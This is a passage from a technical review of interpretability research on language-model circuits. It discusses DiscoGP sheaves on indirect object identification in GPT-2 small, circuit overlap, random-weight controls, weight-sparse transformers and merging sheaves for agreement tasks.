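| Noun, irregular | 19.7% | 6.2% | 19 | 9 |
| Noun after adjective | 23.5% | 7.5% | 23 | 22 |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 25.9% | 6.4% | 33 | 25 |
| Python documentation | 21.3% | 11.0% | 39 | 18 |

Every sheaf in the penalised pairs scores at least 91 per cent, but the IOI pair is probably not typical. The first two sheaves in the penalised series of 20 for IOI have 918 and 949 edges and share 213, an overlap of 12.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, where 20 penalised sheaves shared between 4 and 87 edges, depending on the task.

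Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model's normal operation, unlike backups, which become active only when another mechanism fails. They tested each sheaf with the rest of the model turned off, so the results do not establish that it is active in normal operation. The scores for the complements (the model without a given sheaf) also fit neither active alternatives nor backups.

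| Test | Parallel paths | Main path and backup | IOI sheaves A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |
| B alone | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |
| Model without A | succeeds | succeeds | 46.2% |
| B's contribution while A works | large | near zero | not reported |

Without sheaf A, the model still has 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. This may be because some of the 96 shared edges are necessary to both sheaves, or because the roughly 30,000 edges outside both sheaves interfere with what is left of B. In the first case, A and B would be two routes through the same bottleneck. DiscoGP's completeness loss favours sheaves that contain such bottlenecks, since including one is an easy way to disable the complement.

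### What 20 sheaves have in common

The 20 IOI sheaves give some evidence for a bottleneck. With the penalty, they have 928 edges on average and cover 7,382 different edges in total. Eleven of these, or 0.15 per cent, appear in all 20 sheaves. Chance cannot explain even one edge in this common core, although Chen and colleagues treat the core as negligible. The expected number of edges shared by 20 random sets of this size is less than 10⁻²⁶. Such sets would also cover about 14,300 different edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves do.

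Counting only the edges that appear in every sheaf is a strict test of common structure. If 100 edges each had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in any one sheaf, independently of the others, only about 12 of them would appear in all 20. The intersection can therefore keep shrinking as sheaves are added, even when most of them share most of the important edges.

The 11 edges also reach over 90 per cent accuracy when run alone, with everything else set to zero. Each of the 20 sheaves thus contains the same small sheaf, plus about 917 edges that vary more and add less than ten points of accuracy. Those other edges may make the sheaf's predictions more confident, which lowers the fidelity loss, or they may be included to weaken the complement. Either way, a low overlap computed over all edges mostly reflects differences among edges that contribute little to accuracy.

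### The three-edge sheaf

Chen and colleagues then tested smaller subsets of the 11 edges and found three that score 86.7 per cent alone. They form a single chain:

input → first MLP → value of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is in the second-last layer, since layers and heads are numbered from 0. Deleting the three edges from the penalised sheaves lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the start of the search, DiscoGP found no IOI sheaf above 80 per cent accuracy. Both results suggest an essential core, although a failed search does not prove that no such sheaf exists. The deletion result is also less specific than it looks, because cutting the edge from the input to the first MLP affects everything in a sheaf that reads from that MLP.

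Chen and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea of a core. They split IOI by word order, so that the right name always came first or always came second, and in each case DiscoGP found good sheaves that avoid all three edges and keep less than 3.5 per cent of the total. They infer that the core looks indispensable only if one treats IOI as a single task.

But the split makes the task easier, because a subnetwork can again succeed by always copying the second name, or always the first. Neither shortcut works on the mixed prompts, where every attempt to do without the three edges failed. The split therefore shows other ways to solve two simpler tasks, but it doesn't show another way to find the name that occurs only once.

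The chain handles the names in a surprising way. Wang and colleagues class head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the names it attends to. In the intact model, it attends mainly to the right name and so lowers the logit of the right answer. A sheaf of this head alone might therefore be expected to fail.

The missing edges could explain this. The head's query and key receive nothing from the prompt, so the head attends equally to every position and its output is an average over all the words in the prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John counts twice and Mary once. A head that lowers the logits of names therefore lowers John's about twice as much as Mary's and leaves Mary ahead, whereas a head that raised them would favour John.

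This account follows from the edges that remain, and Chen and colleagues did not test it. It could be tested with prompts in which both names occur twice, where the three edges should do no better than guessing. If it is correct, the sheaf solves IOI by counting names with a head that does the opposite job in the full model. The three edges would then be common to many sheaves even though they are not how the full model does the task.

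Removing the three edges from the full model gives results that are harder to explain.

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| first MLP → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues cite the first rows as proof that no single edge is indispensable. If the edges mattered only as a chain, cutting one would break it and cutting a second would have no further effect. Instead, the second cut lowers accuracy by almost 70 points, and cutting any of three quite different pairs gives nearly the same accuracy. The edges also feed other paths, since many parts of the model take input from the first MLP and some later parts from head 10.7, so the edges could interact. It would still be odd for the model to fail after losing most of the output of a head that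 normally makes the right name less likely. Accuracy of 31 per cent is also well below chance, so the model has not simply lost the ability to do the task.

### Does a proof settle it?

Chen and colleagues support their view with a theorem about what they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis, which is that a task can have several faithful subnetworks that overlap very little. For example, if four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a logit difference, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two. These two pairs form subnetworks that have the same effect but no edge in common.

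The proof generalises this in three steps:

1. Assume that the model is approximately linear, so that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the output on each prompt and a subnetwork's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the possible values of each output into bins of width δ. If there are more subsets of edges than combinations of bins, at least two subsets must fall into the same combination, so their outputs differ by at most δ on every prompt. If there are enough subsets, some pair in the same combination also has a low overlap.
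3. If a subnetwork's logits differ from the full model's by less than half the margin between the top answer and the runner-up, both give the same answer.

The second step of the proof shows only that two subnetworks are close to each other, but the third step requires them to be close to the full model. Two subsets that both add up to 5 are equally far off if the task requires 9. The proof fills this gap by assuming that the outputs of pruned models stay close to the full model's. That is most of what faithfulness means, so the theorem assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. The linearity assumption is also doubtful for a subnetwork that drops 97 per cent of the edges.

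The counting in the second step also fails for realistic numbers. The proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and about 10⁴⁷ subsets. If the only output is the logit difference, sorted into two bins per prompt, 300 prompts give 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, far more than the number of subsets. With ten bins per prompt, the count already fails at 47 prompts.

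A finer graph has many more subsets, but the condition for low overlap is still hard to meet. It holds for only about 22 prompts when subnetworks have 930 of the 32,491 edges, the overlap is at most 5 per cent, and each prompt has ten bins. The XOR networks don't have this problem because they have only four possible inputs.

The theorem does not apply when its counting condition fails, so none of this shows that a task has only one subnetwork. IOI prompts are also very similar, so the outputs on 300 of them do not vary independently, and a proof that accounted for this might need far fewer bins. For now, the evidence for many subnetworks comes from the experiments.

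### Many circuits, one computation?

Subnetworks with different edges can work in the same way. Suppose ten heads each take the name Mary as input, and five earlier parts of the model all supply it. If a subnetwork keeps one source for each head, there are 5¹⁰ possible versions, or nearly 10 million. Two versions chosen at random share, on average, two of their ten edges from sources to heads. That is 2 of the 18 distinct edges across both versions, or 11 per cent, even though every head does the same job in both.

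Chen and colleagues find more agreement on nodes than on edges. Their IOI sheaves A and B have a node overlap of 64 per cent. But the sheaves keep 68 and 73 per cent of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would have an overlap of 54 per cent, so this is weak evidence about whether the same heads perform the task in both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested more directly whether different circuits do the same thing, using the copying task in five Pythia models. They sorted words by how often they occur in the Pile, the models' training text, and made prompts from one frequency band at a time. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, so that word length would not distort the comparison. They drew three fresh samples of prompts for each of the four bands and for a mixed control, which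 gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. This might suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways, but three results speak against it:

- Edges that ACDC selected for only one band also improved copying in the others.
- Internal values from prompts in one band could stand in for those from another.
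- In the four models above 70 million weights, the edges that appear in the circuits for most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference phantom specialisation and say that source-level evaluation hides it. Repeated searches within a single band also found different circuits, which showed no sign of working differently. They think ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs, and that small changes in the prompts affect which one it picks.

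The core in the third result includes edges that appear in the circuits for most bands, not only those in all of them. This matters if the model has several equivalent sources for the same information, because keeping only the edges found in every search can discard all of those sources. Including edges found in most searches can preserve a working set. The same may be true of the edges shared by 20 IOI sheaves.

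Such a negative result could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the tests detected both the structural and functional differences. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that transferred across bands.

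The tests could still have missed some differences. The transfer test can miss an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the tests covered separate token positions or features inside a head or MLP. Copying also follows the same rule for rare and common words, so a single mechanism was likely even before testing.

Niu worked on both this study and the one on IOI sheaves. Both conclude that a search does not recover a unique subnetwork, but they differ on whether different subnetworks mean different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues compared edges, layers and accuracy, but did not test whether corresponding parts of two sheaves carry interchangeable information. Because the IOI sheaves share 11 edges, a common mechanism seems more likely than different ones, at least for the sheaves that this search finds.

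### Circuits that disagree on individual prompts

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges the view that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asked whether two analysts who document the same model for a regulator would reach the same conclusion. The study covers IOI in GPT-2 small and varies seven choices, including the edge-scoring method, ablation type, corrupted prompts and evaluation metric. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

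The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent. Descriptions of the circuits also conflicted, with 48 per cent placing the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late layers.

To see whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked which prompts each one got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so circuits that were right equally often were evidently not right on the same prompts.

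This is good evidence that these circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. A third of them have just ten edges, and the smallest circuits are only about 51 per cent accurate. Two circuits that are close to guessing will disagree however many mechanisms the model has. The most accurate circuits are right about 95 per cent of the time, so two of them would agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts by chance, and kappa depends almost entirely on whether they make the same few mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that mostly do the task well.

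### Looser tests let more subnetworks pass

The number of subnetworks also depends on what they must reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI several times with two losses. When the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, circuits averaged 499 edges, and 226 edges appeared in every run. With a loss that covered only the task, they averaged 320 edges, and 35 appeared in every run. The lowest overlap between two runs was 34 per cent with the first loss and 6 per cent with the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out more generally that asking fewer questions of a model can only increase the number of explanations that answer all of them exactly. Some of the variety among IOI subnetworks therefore comes from testing only which of two names has the higher logit.

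*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a choice between two answers can create alternative subnetworks. It studies individual neurons using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a prompt that asks only for the main character, Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

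Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more.

The neurons' effects roughly add up, which helps explain the pattern. If each neuron shifts the margin by 0.5 and the right answer leads by 1.4, any three neurons can change the answer, and a group of 12 can be split into four separate sets of three. If the right answer leads by 4.2, nine neurons are needed, and any two sets of nine from the same 12 must overlap. In this example, the number of separate sets depends on the size of the lead, not on how many mechanisms the model has.

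These subsets change an answer rather than carry out the task, so they are not circuits or sheaves. But accuracy on IOI has a similar threshold, since a subnetwork's answer counts as correct if it scores Mary even slightly higher than John. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 logits after seeing the results for one of the models, so the link with confidence still needs to be tested on new questions.

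## Does the search find a mechanism or build one?

A DiscoGP search in GPT-2 small sets about 85 million switches. Ordinary training adjusts a similar number of weights, and it can give a network abilities that it did not have before. Setting switches might do the same, which suggests an argument against reading much into a sheaf's accuracy:

1. A sheaf's accuracy depends on the model's weights and on which of them the mask keeps.
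2. The search chooses the mask by checking it against answers to task prompts.
3. With enough options, such a choice can create an ability that the full model never uses.
4. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that the full model does the task the way the sheaf does.

The number of possible masks gives a rough upper limit on how much information the choice of mask can add. There are about 2 to the power of 11 million ways to keep 1.79 per cent of 85 million weights, so a weight mask like the IOI sheaf's could in principle store 11 million bits about the training prompts. A mask that keeps 2.03 per cent of the edges could store about 4,650 bits. A two-way answer takes one bit, so that is enough for the answers to thousands of prompts. The three-edge IOI sheaf could store only about 42 bits, too few for the answers to 50 prompts. It could still be a shortcut that the full model never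 uses, because a simple rule needs few bits.

### Masks on untrained networks

Experiments on untrained networks show that a mask can greatly improve accuracy. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left the weights of small image classifiers at their random starting values and trained only a mask. Guessing scores 10 per cent on both tasks below.

| Task | Simple mask | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled weights | Trained weights |
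|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

The simple mask keeps the weights that became large without changing sign in a trained copy of the network, while the learned masks are found without using a trained copy. Rescaling enlarges the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the removed ones. With this rescaling, an untrained network matches a trained one at recognizing digits.

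Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. In their lottery-ticket experiments, masks tend to remove weights that were already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero finishes what training had started. When they froze the removed weights at their starting values instead, the networks did worse at all but the highest pruning rates.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30 per cent in each layer, and trained the scores with a straight-through estimator, as DiscoGP does with its switches. The resulting subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, the same as a standard network with 21.8 million trained weights.

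They explain this by the number of options. If a subnetwork has a probability q of being good enough, the probability that all S subnetworks fail is roughly

(1 − q)^S

This approaches zero as S grows, however small q is, and S doubles with every weight added to the network. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they are not, but an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues supports the idea. When they made a network wider and kept the number of weights in the subnetwork fixed, accuracy rose because the search had more subnetworks to choose from.

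These masks are much denser than those of sheaves. Ramanujan and colleagues got the best results when they kept 30 to 70 per cent of the weights, and accuracy dropped as the share approached zero. DiscoGP's sheaves keep less than 3 per cent. But choosing between two names is far easier than classifying photographs, and the IOI sheaf has 1.5 million weights, more than five times as many as the whole digit classifier. The image experiments therefore make it plausible that a search could build a sheaf from random weights, but they do not prove it.

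Random weights can also do a task without any mask. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the blocks of two-layer transformers at random values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the models scored 100 per cent on adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and recalling the value that followed a given marker. With vectors of 16 numbers, their scores on these tasks ranged from 1 to 87 per cent. On the recall task, one model developed attention patterns like those of the copying heads in trained models.

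Trained embeddings hold far more information than a mask, so this result is weak evidence about mask training. The result is still relevant to sheaves because DiscoGP leaves the trained embedding and unembedding intact, and random blocks between them may already be capable of a good deal. It also means that a familiar-looking attention pattern is not evidence that training shaped the head that produces it. Zhong and Andreas suggest that studying a model's weights without its behaviour on natural data may reveal little about what it has learned.

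### Running the same search on a randomised model

If a search can build a subnetwork from nothing, it should also succeed on a model with random weights. Cao and colleagues ran this control in BERT, once with random blocks and pretrained word embeddings, and once with everything random. The last column shows the results of ordinary training of all the weights, starting from random blocks.

| Task | Masks, pretrained BERT | Masks, random blocks | Masks, all random | Full training, random blocks |
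|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 79.1 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 81.8 |

The pretrained blocks raise the mask's parsing score by more than 30 points, so most of what the mask uses evidently comes from BERT's training. They raise its part-of-speech score by only 6, probably because the embeddings identify the word, which is often enough to determine the answer. Masks also add less than full training does on parsing and names, which suggests that masking is a fairly weak way to learn those tasks.

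The two models also differ in where the kept weights are. In pretrained BERT they cluster in particular layers, which are lowest for parts of speech and highest for names, while in the model with random blocks they are spread evenly across layers.

This is reassuring about BERT, but less so about DiscoGP. Cao and colleagues obtained these scores with about 55,000 switches, one per neuron, while DiscoGP has more than a thousand times as many. They also trained a classification layer during the search, so the scores on random blocks overstate the mask's effect.

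*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends turning such comparisons into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had not corrected for the large number of points they tested. For a neural network, the test applies the same method to B randomised copies and computes

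p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper demonstrates the test on probes, not circuits. Probes that separated positive from negative film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights.

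A sheaf's accuracy in the trained model cannot show whether DiscoGP found a mechanism there or built one. The test would be to run DiscoGP at the same density on copies of GPT-2 small with random blocks. The copies would need the trained model's answers as targets, because DiscoGP normally imitates the model it prunes and a random model's answers are arbitrary. If the sheaves from the random copies scored 55 per cent on IOI, the 100 per cent in the trained model would depend almost entirely on what the model learned in training. The 100 per cent would be weak evidence of a learned mechanism if the random copies' sheaves scored 95 per cent.

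A clear difference would still not prove that the full model uses the sheaf's mechanism. Trained weights detect names, plurals and countries, so a search could do better with them than with random weights by combining these detectors in a way that the model does not. A different control tests for this by keeping the trained weights and shuffling the answers. If the search then finds an equally small subnetwork for an arbitrary task that the model never learned, the search must have built that subnetwork's mechanism.

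### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested known circuits against other parts of the same trained model. Two of their six circuits were the known circuits of models compiled with Tracr. Researchers had traced the other four by hand, for IOI, the year task, Python documentation and continuing a repeated sequence. The three strictest tests are:

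- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and the year task failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

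Failing the equivalence test is not always serious, because the test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the other half passes.

The four hand-traced circuits did better in a looser comparison. Those for IOI and the year task were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit of that size is likely to lack something essential. If a task needs 50 particular edges and each has a 90 per cent chance of being included, only about one random circuit in 200 will contain them all.

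Beating random circuits also does not show that the search found a mechanism rather than built one, because an optimised subnetwork should beat random, unoptimised ones in either case. On untrained image classifiers, learned masks score 95 per cent on digits, while random masks score no better than guessing. The comparison is more informative for hand-traced circuits, because people found them by following effects in the running model rather than by training millions of mask entries.

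### Errors that cancel

A subnetwork can also give the right answer because the parts that the search removed happen to offset one another. Suppose that five parts contribute to the logit difference between Mary and John:

| Part | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +5 | +2 | −4 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

Removing A, C and D leaves B and E, which also add up to 3. By this measure, the subnetwork is perfectly faithful with two of the five parts, yet it omits the two that matter most. Restoring C alone lowers the total to −1 and changes the answer to John, so the removed parts are not all irrelevant.

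A search has many chances to find such combinations. Twenty parts have about a million subsets, and if each part contributes between −1 and 1, many subsets will add up to almost exactly zero. But the contributions in a subset have to cancel on every prompt, which is much harder when the prompts vary. IOI prompts follow a few templates, so a part may contribute about the same amount on all of them, and a cancellation that works on one prompt may work on the rest.

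Parts of GPT-2 small work against each other on IOI. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit, starting with the least important, its faithfulness did not fall steadily. They attribute this to heads that lower the correct name's logit. They also found that under interchange ablation, replacing only the values in the circuit for IOI or the year task did more damage than replacing the whole model's values. Unlike replacing all the values, replacing only the circuit's mixes values from two prompts. The effect disappeared under zero ablation, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

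One remedy is to repeat the test many times, each time leaving a random selection of the parts outside the circuit switched on. In the example, two of the eight possible selections give the wrong answer. A stricter version uses an adversarial search to find the selection that does the most harm. This search needs limits, such as using one selection for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can break even a good circuit by exploiting noise on single prompts. DiscoGP's random switches provide some protection early in training, when rejected edges still come on occasionally, but much less once the switches have settled.

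### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

If ordinary models are too tangled for us to trust the small circuits found in them, one could train less tangled models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

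They then searched for circuits on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their circuits are much finer-grained than those in GPT-2 small. A node is a single neuron or a single channel (one number in a vector), and an edge is one non-zero weight. The search trains a mask over nodes and replaces the rest with their average values on the training text. At the same loss on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well.

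The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only their nodes, which severely harmed performance on the tasks.

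An independent replication on simple English tasks also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it raised doubts about whether the full models use them:

- **A nonsense task:** the search had to find a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".
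- **Changed roles:** in the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit it attends equally to every word, and works only because the remaining value channels respond to little besides names.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts:** the search used sentences with a man and a woman, where the pronoun had to match the first person. A circuit could solve these by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun.

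Layer normalisation may explain part of this, because it rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 100, with 5 units in the direction that favours "she", and the circuit's has length 10, with 2 units in that direction. After rescaling, the circuit favours "she" four times as strongly, although it contributes less than half as much. When the replication forced circuits to use the full model's scale, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The change made circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another, so it is not a complete fix.

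One reply to this critique is that the replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and using average values instead might have given more faithful ones. Another is that the nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, so the search does respond to what the model has learned. The results are also evidence against the search method, not against training sparse models. But the 16-fold difference comes from a similar search, so it may partly reflect how easily a small circuit can be built in each kind of model.

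Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation can push a model into unusual states, but argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for parts removed at random, but a search that compares huge numbers of combinations can select the cases where it helps. They also gave the procedure more chances to fit the task by running the search 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings, then adjusting the scale and offset of the final logits.

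They concede that their circuits do not fully meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. It requires that the result stay the same when a part outside the circuit takes any value it has on other text, not just its average. It also requires that two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. In early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

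### Evidence that the full model uses the mechanism

Researchers most often defend a subnetwork by its accuracy on held-out prompts. This test rules out a mask that has only memorised answers, and the drop on unseen PARAREL facts shows why the test is needed. But the masks on untrained image classifiers also did well on images that the search had not used. Because a search can build a mechanism that generalises, held-out accuracy is not evidence that the mechanism existed before the search. Prompts on which the full model and a likely shortcut give different answers are more useful, such as the sentences about two people of the same gender.

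Complement accuracy gives more evidence about the full model. If removing a sheaf reduces IOI accuracy to chance, the model must depend on something in the sheaf. An untrained network cannot provide this evidence because its accuracy is already at chance. But the drop may come from removing one part that many tasks need, and it does not show how the sheaf's parts work together. DiscoGP also trains its masks to bring the complement close to guessing, so complement accuracy near chance is partly a sign that the optimisation worked. Gao and colleagues' necessity test is more independent because their search rewards only low task loss and small size.

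The strongest evidence comes from using the subnetwork to predict something about the full model that the search did not optimise. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list.

Suppose the circuit treats a list as nested when its average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit treats it as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake. The unpruned model made both errors, and its errors on long lists tracked the strength of the averaged signal.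 Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. If the search had built the circuit rather than found it, the circuit would probably not have predicted such specific failures. Still, this was one of only three circuits that the team studied by hand, and they chose those tasks because they seemed simple.

Researchers can also make the same change to an internal value in the subnetwork and the full model, then compare their outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to the model that computes "A or B", where a subnetwork with only B is accurate on every input. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the full model outputs 1 but the subnetwork still outputs 0. This reveals the path through A, which accuracy alone did not show.

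If a sheaf and the full model agree under such interventions, that covers only the changes someone has tried, and a different explanation might pass the same tests. Disagreement is easier to interpret. On IOI, one could replace the value on a sheaf's edge with its value from a prompt with the names swapped, then check whether the sheaf's and GPT-2 small's answers change together. The three-edge sheaf would probably fail this test, because its last head plays a different role in the full model.

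## What does a subnetwork show that the whole model does not?

Testing GPT-2 small on many sentences like "Susan revealed" shows that it correctly chooses "herself" over "themselves", but not how. If a probe trained on the model's internal vectors can predict from the vector at "revealed" whether the subject is one person or several, that information is present there, though later parts of the model may never use it. A sheaf shows, as neither method can, that a particular 1.4 per cent of the weights and 1.9 per cent of the edges, together with the embedding and unembedding, are enough to make the choice. Researchers can also combine sheaves for different tasks and compare their parts.

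### Merging two sheaves

Yu and colleagues merged pairs of sheaves for the six agreement tasks by keeping every weight and edge that is in at least one of the two. There is no guarantee that the result will work. Suppose that a node in sheaf A reads a vector a through the weights W_A, and that the same node in sheaf B reads b through different weights W_B. If the node is linear, the merged sheaf computes

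(W_A + W_B)(a + b) = W_A·a + W_B·b + W_A·b + W_B·a

The last two terms occur in neither sheaf, and neither search checked that they are harmless.

Each column of the table shows the percentage accuracy on one task, and each row names the sheaf that Yu and colleagues merged with that task's own sheaf.

| Merged with | Reflexive, gender | Reflexive, number | Noun, regular | Noun, irregular | Noun after adjective | Irregular noun after adjective |
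|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0 | 100 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Reflexive, gender | – | 98.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| Reflexive, number | 94.0 | – | 99.7 | 100 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Noun, regular | 92.3 | 86.3 | – | 93.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Noun, irregular | 91.3 | 80.3 | 93.7 | – | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Noun after adjective | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 90.5 | – | 94.9 |
| Irregular noun after adjective | 91.7 | 90.1 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.2 | – |

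The 30 scores for the merged sheaves average 93.3 per cent, compared with 96.8 for the separate sheaves. Each merged sheaf contributes two of these scores, one for each of its tasks, and merging can raise one while lowering the other. Merging the sheaves for reflexive number and irregular nouns raises accuracy on the nouns from 95.3 to 100 per cent but lowers it on the reflexives from 100 to 80.3.

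Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has at least some modularity. Alternatively, a sheaf may keep working when extra parts of almost any kind are added. The full model contains all six sheaves and does all six tasks nearly perfectly, so adding more of the trained model must eventually help. The rise on regular nouns from 94.7 to 99.7 per cent, after merging with either reflexive sheaf, may be an early part of that improvement.

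Merging each sheaf with an equal number of random weights and edges would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent, the original result would be weak evidence of modularity. Running each unmerged sheaf on the other tasks would also help. Kisako and colleagues do this with circuits, dividing the score of task B's circuit on task A by the score of A's own circuit. If two agreement sheaves can already do each other's tasks, we learn little from merging them. Yu and colleagues report neither control. They suggest that merged sheaves might perform more complex tasks, but tested them only on the original tasks, one at a time.

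If tasks have separate modules, removing one task's module should leave performance on the other tasks intact. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification (IOI) and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They scored the attention heads and MLPs on 1,000 prompts per task and kept those that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the prompts. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all the tasks. With EAP-IG scores, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

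The circuits for different tasks are largely the same. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. When Li and Subramani used single MLP neurons instead, the difference between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's rose to 29.4 points. But the recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical prompt, so they describe the task as a whole poorly.

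### Overlap between tasks

Since edges connect whole heads and MLPs, one would expect sheaves for different tasks to share more edges than weights, and they do.

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Weight overlap | Weights shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive gender, regular noun | 14.9% | 2.69% | 8,020 |
| Reflexive number, regular noun | 16.2% | 1.12% | 14,816 |
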